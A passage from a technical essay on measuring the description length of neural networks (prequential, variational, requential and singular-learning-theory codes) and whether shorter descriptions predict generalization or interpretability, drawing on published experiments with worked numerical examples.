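| 5,001–20,000 | trained on the first 5,000 | 1.2 | 18,000 |
| 20,001–50,000 | trained on the first 20,000 | 0.7 | 21,000 |
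| All | | | 49,852 |

Bob can now train on all 50,000 labels and obtain the finished network. Suppose this network, had he owned it from the start, would have encoded the same labels at 0.1 bits each, or 5,000 bits in total. Yang and colleagues call the difference the regret:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \hat{L}$$

Here $L_{\text{preq}}$ is the prequential code length and $\hat{L}$ is the finished network's loss on the training labels. The regret in the example is 44,852 bits. Blier and Ollivier interpret such a difference as the amount of information the trained parameters contain about the labels.

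This interpretation also accounts for networks that memorize. Suppose the labels are random. A large network can still memorize them all, so its loss in hindsight is close to zero. But almost no set of random labels can be encoded in much less than 166,000 bits, so the regret is at least about 166,000 bits, nearly four times as much as before, even though the number of parameters is the same.

The result also depends on which final loss we subtract. If the finished network needs 0.6 bits per label on new photographs, and we subtract that rate instead of its rate on the training labels, the difference falls from 44,852 bits to 19,852. This second quantity is the excess description length, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from the regret because it requires separate test data.

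Strictly speaking, the regret is not the length of any message that contains the network. As Yang and colleagues point out, every bit of the prequential code encodes a label. They prove a more limited connection. When the finished network fits nearly all the training labels, the expected regret is an upper bound on a description length of its parameters, for a decoder that knows how likely training is to produce each possible network. Those probabilities depend on the unknown source of the labels, so nobody can build this decoder. (Their experiments test whether the regret tracks the generalization gap.)

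The regret also depends heavily on the initialization. If Alice and Bob started from the finished parameters instead of random ones, the first network would already encode the labels well and the regret would be close to zero. This repeats the earlier example of the machine made to order, with a trained network in place of the coin tosses. Starting from a pretrained network that both can download is a milder case.

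### One network, five totals

The counts for the example are below. The second column uses the regret for the prequential code, and the code lengths for the labels are again invented.

| Way of counting | Bits for the network | Bits for the labels | Total | What Bob has besides the photographs and the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per parameter | 32,000,000 | 5,000 | 32,005,000 | number format |
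| 16 bits per parameter | 16,000,000 | 5,000 | 16,005,000 | number format |
| Pruned and quantized | 870,000 | 6,000 | 876,000 | format of the compressed file |
| Variational | 50,000 | 40,000 | 90,000 | prior, training procedure |
| Prequential | 44,852 | 5,000 | 49,852 | initialization, training procedure |

The largest figure for the network is about 700 times the smallest. Only the last two totals are below the 166,000 bits needed to encode the labels without a network, so someone counting only stored parameters would conclude that the network had compressed nothing.

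People usually leave out the length of the free items because they consider it small. It is small for a large language model, but here a 10-kilobyte training script would add 80,000 bits and bring the prequential total to about 130,000. Leaving out the script is harmless when comparing two networks that both use it, since it would add the same amount to each. The omission matters more when someone compares a network with a method that needs hardly any code.

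### Blier and Ollivier's measurements

In 2018 the variational code was the traditional way to compute description lengths for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier compared it with the prequential code on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. They looked for the network that gave the shortest message under each code:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
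| Variational code | 22,200 or 24,100 bits | 89,000 bits |
| Prequential code | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

(They report both figures for the variational code on MNIST.) The networks with the shortest prequential codes were also accurate, getting 99.5% of new digits and 93.3% of new photographs right. The networks with the shortest variational codes were smaller, and the one for CIFAR-10 got fewer than 70% of new photographs right.

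The result surprised them because variational training directly minimizes the variational code length, while ordinary training doesn't minimize the prequential one. They could not explain the gap. The optimization may have been imperfect, or the simple distributions they used for β, which treat the parameters as independent, may have been too crude. The long variational codes were therefore evidence about the method rather than about how complex a network has to be.

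Prequential lengths are also only upper bounds. A large network trained on very few labels can make confident but wrong predictions, and the labels it gets wrong take many bits to encode. On CIFAR-10, sending labels without a network takes 3.32 bits per label. The best network encoded individual blocks in less than that after about 1,000 labels, but its running total did not fall below the total without a network until 5,000 labels. Blier and Ollivier reduced the total from 45,300 to 34,600 bits by letting Alice switch between several networks and tell Bob which one to use for each block. The large network at the end was no simpler than before, so the reduction came entirely from encoding the early labels in fewer bits.

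### Counting the size of a language model

A language model can compress text because it gives a probability to each possible next piece. Arithmetic coding encodes the whole text as one number, which avoids wasting bits by rounding up the code length of each piece separately. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, narrows it for each piece in proportion to that piece's probability, and sends a number from the last interval. The message is at most a couple of bits longer than the model's total log loss. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that the quality of the compression therefore depends almost entirely on the model's predictions.

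In 2023 Delétang and colleagues used this method to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, images and speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters. They also trained small models of their own on the first tenth of the Wikipedia text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Text, model not counted | Text, model counted | Images, model not counted |
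|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 | 70.7 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 57.9 |
| Small model, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 | 215.8 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 211.3 | 62.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 14,008.3 | 48.0 |

If the models' own sizes are not counted, the largest model compresses text best. Although it was trained mainly on text, it also compresses images better than PNG, a format designed for images, which reduces them to 58.5% of their original size. Counting the parameters at 2 bytes each adds 140 gigabytes to the compressed size of a one-gigabyte file. The largest model then comes last by a wide margin, and the small model comes first for text.

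Both rankings are valid. Leaving out the parameters makes sense if Bob already has Chinchilla and wants to receive files. But the 8.3% figure is then no evidence that Chinchilla is simple, and Chinchilla may have achieved it partly by memorizing text, since its training data included Wikipedia. Including the parameters avoids these problems but makes the result depend on how much text there is to compress. If the rates in the table held for any amount of text, the largest model would give a shorter total description than the small one only above about 1.6 terabytes.

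A prequential count would have replaced the 140 gigabytes with the size of the training script. Delétang and colleagues mention this option but did not use it because both sender and receiver would have had to train the model during compression.

### Structure that a bounded computer can find

A prequential code length includes the cost of noise in the data, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure intended to correct both. Take a source of data X and a time limit T. Among all programs that can compute probabilities for the data and generate samples within the limit, find the program P* that minimizes

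$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]$$

where |P| is the program's length in bits. This is a two-part code with a time limit. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the source, and the second term, evaluated for P*, is its time-bounded entropy. The first is the structure a computer can find within the limit, and the second is what still looks random to it.

The output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a computer without the seed can't find the pattern in a reasonable time. For that computer, the output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

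Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. In each experiment, a language model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. With rule 15, the model learned the task quickly, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, it made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. With rule 54, it kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. The results differed even though the three programs that generate the data are almost identical in length.

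Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from trained networks. One estimate is the area under the training curve and above the final loss, which is essentially the regret. They acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result need not be an upper bound. The implied program also may not run within the time limit.

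Their second method, requential coding, produces an actual message that Alice can send Bob to describe a network. Alice first trains a teacher network on the real data. She then trains a student network on samples from the teacher, and Bob trains an identical student on the same samples. Bob already has the student's current predictions, so Alice only needs to send the extra information he needs to recover each sample. Suppose the teacher gives a symbol a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1, while the student gives both 0.5. Encoding a sample with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit. Requential coding takes 0.53 bits, the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions, plus an overhead that is negligible for large batches. When the student and teacher agree, only the overhead remains, however noisy the data are.

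The prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones, though the two tended to rank datasets similarly. Both omit the architecture, initialization and training algorithm, treating them as small constants. Background knowledge can make a much larger difference. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, gives the example of a simulator that generates artificial financial crises. If the learner receives the simulator's source code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse.

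Epiplexity was designed for choosing training data, not models. It is a property of the data and the time limit, because its definition determines which program is measured. The requential code can measure a particular network, but only if the network was trained the way that code requires.

### Flat minima

Another approach estimates the length from the region around the trained parameters. If small changes to the parameters hardly affect the training loss, the network is in a flat minimum, and a few digits per parameter are enough to describe it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used this argument in 1997 to suggest that networks in flat minima should predict well. According to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), a common measure of flatness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most.

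*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this measure can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Many networks use rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. A tiny network might multiply its input by *a*, apply a rectifier and multiply the result by *b*. If *a* becomes ten times larger and *b* ten times smaller, the output stays the same for every input.

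Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, so the squared error is $(ab-1)^2$. Whenever a and b are positive and ab = 1, the error is zero and the largest curvature is $2(a^2+b^2)$. This curvature is 4 for a = b = 1 and about 20,000 for a = 0.01 and b = 100. The two networks compute the same function, so they predict equally well on new data.

Measuring the volume of the flat region doesn't solve the problem, because in such networks every minimum has a flat region of infinite volume unless a layer's weights are all zero, as Dinh and colleagues prove. They also show that re-parameterizing a network, which means describing the same functions with different numbers, can turn a sharp minimum into a flat one or a flat one into a sharp one. They argue that flatness means little until someone specifies the parameterization, though they don't deny that flat minima often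 went with good predictions in experiments. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found artificial tasks in which both sharp and flat networks generalized perfectly.

### Singular learning theory

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, base a description length on volume while avoiding the infinite regions. They limit the parameters to a bounded set W. A model then gets the code length

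$$\log_2 \frac{\text{volume of } W}{\text{volume of the parameters that give nearly the same predictions}}$$

where "nearly" means within a small KL divergence ε. A model that many settings of the parameters can produce has a short code.

The classical figure of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter for $n$ data points assumes that different parameters always give different predictions. For a million parameters and 50,000 labels, it gives 7.8 million bits, while Blier and Ollivier's best network for CIFAR-10 had a prequential total of 45,300 bits. The rectifier example shows that the assumption is false for neural networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which covers such models.

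For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and ε is one millionth. If the divergence from the true distribution is $a^2+b^2$, the acceptable parameters form a tiny disc, and the code length is 20.3 bits. If the model depends only on the product of the parameters and the divergence is $(ab)^2$, the acceptable parameters form a cross along both axes, and the code length is 7.0 bits.

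Urdshals and colleagues let ε shrink in proportion to 1/n, since finer distinctions would only record noise. They prove that a two-part code exists whose excess length, compared with a code based on the true distribution, is

$$\lambda \log n - (r-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the acceptable volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and r is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the classical case, λ is half the number of parameters. For the disc λ is 1, and for the cross it is 1/2. The O(1) term stays bounded as the amount of data grows, but it may still be big for a large network.

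The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, and its decoder would need to know volumes in a space with perhaps billions of dimensions. In practice, people estimate λ near the trained parameters. Urdshals and colleagues did this for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Models with larger estimates tended to tolerate less compression, and for quantization the relation was nearly linear over much of training. This is evidence that the estimates measure something real, but nobody knows the true λ of a large language model.

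### Which counts survive re-parameterization

λ stays the same under a smooth change of parameters that has a smooth inverse. Within a bounded set, such a change stretches volumes by a limited factor, so the code length changes by at most a constant that doesn't depend on n. As with the invariance theorem, this constant can be large. If the new parameters double distances in each of a million directions around one solution but not around another, the difference between their code lengths changes by a million bits.

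Other changes alter λ itself. Suppose a model has a single parameter a between −1 and 1, its divergence is $a^2$, and ε is again one millionth. Its code length is then 10 bits. If we write a as $u^3$ and use u as the parameter, the model can express the same things, but the code length falls to 3.3 bits and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The learning coefficient therefore stays the same under the re-parameterizations that mathematicians usually consider, but not under all of those that Dinh and colleagues allow.

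Rescaling the weights can also lengthen the variational code if the prior stays fixed. Suppose a and b in the tiny rectifier network each take 3.3 bits, as in the earlier example with a centre of 0.05. Making a ten times larger and b ten times smaller, along with their distributions, raises the total for the pair from 6.7 to 78 bits. If Alice and Bob changed the prior in the same way, the total would stay at 6.7 bits, because KL divergence doesn't depend on the choice of parameters. Alice can also avoid the increase by sending the original version, since description length lets her choose the shortest of many equivalent descriptions. Flatness is a property of the particular version she has.

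The prequential code depends only on predictions, so rescaling a trained network leaves it unchanged. Rescaling the network before training can change the code, because the optimizer then takes different steps and may reach different predictions. Dinh and colleagues count batch normalization, a common technique that rescales signals inside a network during training, as a re-parameterization. The prequential code became shorter when Blier and Ollivier added batch normalization to one of their networks and also trained it on artificially varied photographs, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

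The definition of epiplexity covers every program within the time limit, so it depends on the universal machine that runs the programs rather than on a network's parameters. Finzi and colleagues still estimate it using networks with particular parameters and training settings, and they have to tune those settings to get close to the shortest code.

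## Do neural networks with shorter descriptions generalize better?

Among networks trained in nearly the same way, those with shorter descriptions usually have a smaller generalization gap. This gap is the difference between a network's error on new data from the same source and its error on the training data. The evidence is much weaker for networks of different kinds. When the new data come from a different source, the network with the shortest description can be the worst choice.

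### Regret and the gap in 639 networks

The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared each network's generalization gap with its prequential regret, the extra bits it takes to encode the training labels while the network is still learning. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar photograph collection with 100 classes. All were ResNets, a standard design for image recognition.

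The 540 networks cover only 27 combinations of settings, made from three depths, three batch sizes (the number of photographs per training step) and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Yang and colleagues trained each combination with four random seeds on each of five different subsets of 15,000 photographs. Following an earlier study, they calculated correlations only for networks that got more than 85% of the training photographs right.

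| Quantity compared with the gap (CIFAR-10) | Pearson, gap in loss | Pearson, gap in error rate | Spearman, gap in loss | Kendall, gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Rival with the highest Pearson correlation | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Information in the parameters alone | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Kendall's compares networks in pairs. A value of 0.68 means that choosing the network with the lower regret would also pick the one with the smaller gap in about 84% of pairs.

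The last row of the table gives an estimate of how much information the parameters contain about the training set. It is the only alternative that measures the model's complexity alone. Yang and colleagues attribute its low figures to the estimation, which requires fitting a probability distribution over all the parameters, so the figures are weak evidence against the quantity itself.

On CIFAR-100 the correlations were again 0.9 or higher. Of the 99 networks tested, 87 have the same depth and differ only in weight decay, in dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) or in the random seed. Three networks had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on a description length. Heavy weight decay had kept these three from learning, and they classified fewer than 25% of the training photographs correctly.

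Part of the correlation between the regret and the gap in loss follows from how they are defined. The regret per label is the average loss on photographs the network had not yet trained on, minus the finished network's loss on the training set. The gap in loss is the loss on test photographs minus the same training loss. The blocks grow in size, so a network trained on the first seven-eighths of the photographs encodes roughly the last eighth, which is an ordinary test on unseen data. A good check would be whether the last block's loss, minus the training loss, predicts the gap just as well. If it did, the rest of the code length would add nothing. The published comparison doesn't include this check.

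A network with a small gap can also be inaccurate. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every photograph has a regret of zero and a gap of zero, but it is wrong 90% of the time.

### What the theorem guarantees

To prove their link between the expected regret and a description length of the finished parameters θ, Yang and colleagues have to assume that

$$Q_\theta(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}) \ge T(\text{labels} \mid \text{images}, \theta)$$

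The left side is the probability the network gives the actual training labels. The right side is the probability of those labels given that training ended at exactly θ. The condition fails for a network that fits poorly, because the left side is then small. It also fails if the parameters practically identify the labels, because the right side is then close to 1.

Nobody can check this directly because there is no formula for the right side. Yang and colleagues expect it to hold in typical training, where they expect many different sets of labels to lead to the same parameters. That overlap seems doubtful when parameters are stored at full precision, since changing one label changes the training steps, and with millions of parameters each set of labels could easily produce a different result. They test the theorem indirectly by checking whether the regret tracks the gap, but the last-block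 comparison shows that it could do so for other reasons.

From this description length they derive a guarantee about test errors. It covers a fixed pool of labelled examples, which chance splits into m for training and n for testing, and they leave an extension to all future examples as an open problem. The guarantee has a more serious weakness. It rules out a number of test errors only if a random split would produce such an outcome with a probability below

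$$\frac{\delta}{2\binom{m+n}{m}} \cdot 2^{-2\,\mathbb{E}[R]/\delta}$$

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and E[R] is the expected regret. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. Exactly one of the $\binom{m+n}{m}$ possible splits puts all the errors in the test set, so the probability of this outcome is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. That is above the threshold, however small the regret. Training errors only raise the probability further. The guarantee therefore never excludes a test error of 100%.

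The binomial coefficient appears because the description has to state which examples were used for training. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, this alone takes about 39,000 bits. The argument for the regret depends on the correlations rather than on this guarantee.

### Networks trained alike and unlike models

The networks in these experiments share a design and a training recipe, so the decoder hardly changes from one to the next. But the regrets of two unlike models are measured with different decoders. A pretrained network, for example, may have a low regret only because the receiver already has its starting parameters.

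Suppose the regret tracks the gap perfectly within each kind of network, with these invented figures:

| Network | Regret per label | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, A | 0.9 bits | 10 points |
| From scratch, B | 1.5 bits | 20 points |
| Pretrained, C | 0.2 bits | 10 points |
| Pretrained, D | 0.8 bits | 20 points |

Ranking by regret correctly puts A ahead of B and C ahead of D, but it also puts D ahead of A, although D's gap is twice as large. A correlation within one kind of network does not rule out such an offset between kinds. It is even less useful for comparing a network with a set of hand-written rules, which has no regret because nobody trained it block by block.

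The correlations support a more modest use of the regret, such as choosing the weight decay for a ResNet. But computing the regret takes up to 40 rounds of training, and setting aside some photographs for a test would usually take less computation.

### Weakening the preference for simplicity

A correlation also does not show whether simplicity helps networks generalize. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) investigated this by changing how strongly a network favours simple functions.

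Mingard and colleagues' networks learned Boolean functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes a function completely, and there are $2^{128}$ functions. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity K by how well a Lempel–Ziv method compresses its string. When the random parameters had a small spread, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. In networks with tanh units, which squash every signal into the range from −1 to 1, a larger spread weakened this preference for simple functions.

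They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until there were no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. For each target function they used 1,000 random starting points. When the target was simple, the networks with the strong preference made far fewer test errors than those with the weak one. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did poorly. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance.

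Even the weak preference made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. Mingard and colleagues attribute its failure to the far greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows like $2^K$, so a preference of $2^{-K}$ just cancels the growth and makes all levels of complexity about equally probable. If the preference were $2^{-0.8K}$ instead, a level 100 bits higher would have $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much total probability, and the network would nearly always find a complex function.

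In another experiment, the researchers set a complexity limit and discarded every function above it. Test errors were lowest when the limit equalled the target function's complexity. With a lower limit, the learners usually couldn't fit the training examples, so the shortest description was not the best one.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the preference for simplicity changed while the design and the number of parameters stayed the same. But a larger spread pushes the network into what physicists call a chaotic regime, which may alter more than that preference. Mingard and colleagues also could not make the preference much stronger than usual, so they could not test whether doing so would help or hurt.

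They found a similar pattern with 1,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. A larger spread and more layers each led to more errors. For MNIST, they measured complexity by the density of the boundaries at which the network's answer changes, not by compressed length. When they replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, the advantage of the simplicity-biased networks shrank.

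### Simple for which compressor?

Sterkenburg objects to treating Lempel–Ziv as a universal measure of simplicity because codes correspond to probabilities. Any method that predicts with probabilities has its own code and prefers whatever is short in that code. The claim that networks prefer simple functions is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which compressor is used to measure simplicity.

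The Boolean experiment depends on a choice of this kind. Writing a function as a string requires listing the 128 input combinations in some order. If they are in binary counting order, the function that copies the first input is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses very well. If someone shuffles the list, the same function looks like a random string, even though the network and its predictions haven't changed.

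Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results. Nobody designed the Lempel–Ziv measure for neural networks, so the match is a discovery about these networks. They also suggest that the success of neural networks in science reflects something deep about nature, but this needs other evidence, because they themselves chose the target functions in the Boolean experiments.

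### Guarantees for language models

Researchers have tried to use short descriptions to guarantee how well large language models generalize. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the approach back to Zhou and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that a network should generalize well if people can shorten its code without making it perform worse. But the Occam bound becomes useless for very long descriptions. A useful result is called "non-vacuous", a low standard that requires only that it rule out something, such as an error rate no better than random guessing.

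Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They compressed the difference between the random starting parameters and the trained ones. To do this, they combined training along a limited number of random directions with low-rank adaptation, which writes the change in a large table of parameters as the product of two much thinner tables. Low-rank adaptation alone gave vacuous bounds on the error rate, but the combination gave non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million parameters, and larger models had better bounds. They concluded that larger models are not simply better at regurgitating their training data.

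A generalization bound obtained by compressing a neural network applies to the compressed model, so it doesn't show that the original model generalizes well. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), only compressed variants of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text had non-vacuous bounds, while the fluent models that people use had none.

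The compression had to be so severe because each document counted as a single example. Suppose the training set has 10 million documents and we want a margin of 50 percentage points. The Occam bound then allows a description of 7.2 million bits, which is 0.009 bits per parameter for a model with 800 million parameters. If each document contains 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and every token counts as an example, the limit rises to 7.2 billion bits, or 9 bits per parameter, which ordinary rounding can achieve. Tokens in the same text depend on one another, so the derivation for independent examples no longer applies, but the 2024 work obtained non-vacuous bounds by counting tokens for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

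Rounding a network's parameters can greatly overstate its description length. If a network with billions of parameters has trained on only a few examples, it must have a short description, because the examples and the training procedure determine it completely. Yet its rounded parameters would still take up billions of bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a message that records only which of the student network's own samples the teacher network picks.

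The resulting descriptions take about 1 bit per parameter for language models whose size and amount of training text make the best use of the available computing power. If such a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and we treated the tokens as independent, the margin would be about 13% of the range of the loss. At 4 bits per parameter, it would be 26%. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, better than those from 4-bit rounding even assuming that rounding does no harm. The bounds tighten as models grow. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had much shorter descriptions, which contradicts the idea that more parameters mean more complexity.

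Their guarantee covers the student, not the conventionally trained teacher, although the student's loss stays close to the teacher's. They also calculate the length of the message without sending it. One way of choosing the samples would require generating about $2^{100}$ candidates for a 100-bit step, which no computer could do. The bound is still valid because it only requires that the code exist.

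Bounds are easier to obtain when few parameters change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) defines a model's description length as the size of its file after rounding and compression with Brotli, an ordinary compression program. If someone adapts a published model by adjusting 100 numbers, each rounded to 4 bits, the description takes 400 bits, because the published model can be part of the decoder. With 10,000 new examples, the margin is about 12 points.

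### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

All of these results concern new data from the same source as the training data. A preference for short descriptions can be harmful on inputs from a different source, which researchers call out of distribution. For example, a network trained to tell water birds from land birds may learn to look for water in the background, and then misclassify a duck photographed on a lawn.

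Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use two-part codes to predict when a network will rely on such a shortcut. A model that uses only one feature has a fixed cost L, for describing the model, and a cost of h bits for each label. For N labels the total is L + Nh. The colour of an image might be a cheap but unreliable feature and the shape of an object a more expensive and more reliable one. The shape gives the shorter total once

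$$N > \frac{L_{\text{shape}} - L_{\text{colour}}}{h_{\text{colour}} - h_{\text{shape}}}$$

Suppose the colour model takes 50 bits to describe and the shape model takes 2,000. If the colour model predicts 75% of the labels correctly, it takes 0.81 bits to encode each label. If the shape model takes 0.1 bits per label, it gives the shorter total description after about 2,700 examples. If the colour model is right only 60% of the time, this happens after about 2,200.

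To test this, Marty and colleagues built a set of images from handwritten digits and trained networks to decide whether each digit was at least 5. The images came from two groups, which they call environments, with opposite links between colour and label. In their first scenario, three-quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The shape of the digit always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. The networks relied on colour when they had few training images and switched to shape when they had more.

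In the second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and 15% of the labels were wrong for the digit shown, which limited a network that used only shape to 85% accuracy. Each image also had a pattern in its last column of pixels, drawn from one set of 50 patterns in one environment and a different set of 50 in the other. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and combine it with colour to predict every label correctly. The networks used shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but switched to the patterns when trained on more. A longer list of patterns should delay the switch, because it takes more bits to describe.

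Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a Pearson correlation of 0.976. The real networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, while the theory predicts a sudden change. Marty and colleagues estimated each description length by training the same type of network on images in which only one feature was informative. The result therefore shows that the speed at which a network learns a feature on its own predicts when it will prefer that feature in a mixture. It doesn't show that other kinds of models would rank the features by simplicity in the same order.

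The experiments show that choosing the model with the shortest total description can lead to an unreliable one when there is either too little data or too much. With too little data, the unreliable network uses colour. It has almost no generalization gap, since it is right about 75% of the time on both old and new images, but it would be right only 25% of the time if the proportions of the two environments were reversed. With too much data, the unreliable network has memorized the patterns, and it is more accurate than the network that uses shape only while the patterns are familiar.

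Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of training data could sometimes keep a network using the reliable feature. But finding the right amount requires knowing which feature is reliable and shuffling the others to make them uninformative. They could do this because they had built the images. For an opaque model trained on ordinary data, nobody has a list of the features. Their tests were also small, using networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels.

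To get around the simplicity bias, Damien Teney and three co-authors trained a diverse set of models in 2022 instead of a single one, and some of them did better out of distribution. But someone still has to choose among the models, and choosing the shortest could mean choosing one that relies on the shortcut.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends preferring complex solutions to simple ones for hard problems. Engineers have worked on computer vision for decades, so a trivial solution probably doesn't exist, and an apparent one most likely relies on a shortcut, even if it passes a test on held-out data. One proposal is to train a small network first. If it does well on a supposedly hard problem, the data probably contain a shortcut. This method requires knowing beforehand how hard the problem is, because a small network will also do well on an easy one.

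## Is a model with a short description easier to understand?

A short description doesn't always make a model easier to understand. Nobody can predict what some very short programs will do without running them, and some very long descriptions are easy to read. If short descriptions did make networks easier to understand, people would have a reason to prefer them that doesn't depend on test errors. For example, someone who understood how a network recognizes water birds would notice that it was relying on the water.

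### Eight bits and forty thousand

In the simplest cellular automata, every cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits, one for each combination, describe the rule completely. Under rule 254, a cell becomes 1 if any of the three is 1. If only one cell starts as 1, the block of ones grows by one cell on each side at every step, so you can work out without running the rule that it will have 2,001 cells after 1,000 steps.

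Rule 30 also takes eight bits. A cell becomes 1 if either its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the other two cells is 1, but not both. From a single 1, the next rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111, and the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with no evident pattern. Finding the middle cell after 1,000 steps directly means working out about half a million cells, which would take nearly six days without a break at one cell a second. Similarly, a programmer can check every line of a pseudorandom generator and know its seed, but will usually have to run it to find the millionth bit.

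Suppose a delivery company sets the fee for each of 10,000 postcodes by picking one of 16 amounts at random. The list of fees takes 40,000 bits, 5,000 times as many as rule 30, and no code chosen before the fees are picked is likely to shorten it much. A clerk can still look up any fee in seconds.

### Kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The third meaning, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee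 for deep learning on a new problem.

Description length matters mainly for simulatability, and only for part of it. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the model or to the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree with a million leaves is too big to read, but if it is balanced, a person can reach a prediction by answering about 20 yes-or-no questions. Rule 30 is short enough to read, but the amount of computation is an obstacle. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

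Shortening a description can make it harder to read. A compressed file of a decision tree is shorter than the tree, but a person who opens the file can't understand it. The shortest program for an object is always unreadable in this way, because any substantial regularity left in it would allow a shorter program.

### Logical depth

Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, proposes a measure of the computation that length leaves out. He calls an object logically deep if it contains internal evidence of a long computation. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) use a simple version of the definition in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*:

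$$\text{depth}_c(x) = \min\{\text{time}(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le C(x) + c\}$$

Here |p| is the length of the program p, and C(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x without the requirement that programs form a prefix code. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. Without the allowance c, a slow program could determine the depth just by being one bit shorter than a fast one. According to *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020), Bennett eventually settled on a version that instead requires the program itself to be hard to compress. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that any account in which a deep object arose more quickly has to include many bits of ad hoc assumptions.

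A million coin tosses are shallow because a program that contains them can print them immediately. A million zeros are also shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of π. A short program can compute two million digits and discard the first million, but he knew of no program that was both short and fast, and he notes that the string's depth is unproven. The thousandth row of rule 30 is a candidate for the same reason, but it would be shallow if someone found a shortcut for computing it.

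Depth also depends on the machine. In Bennett's example, one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t, so 1,000 steps on the faster machine could become about a million on the slower one.

One of his constructions suggests why inspecting a model piece by piece could fail. It starts with a deep string x and a string r of coin tosses of the same length. A third string, y, marks the positions where they differ. Both r and y look like noise and are almost certainly shallow, but anyone who has both can recover x immediately. If one part of a network stored r and another stored y, neither part would show any structure by itself.

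### Structure and noise

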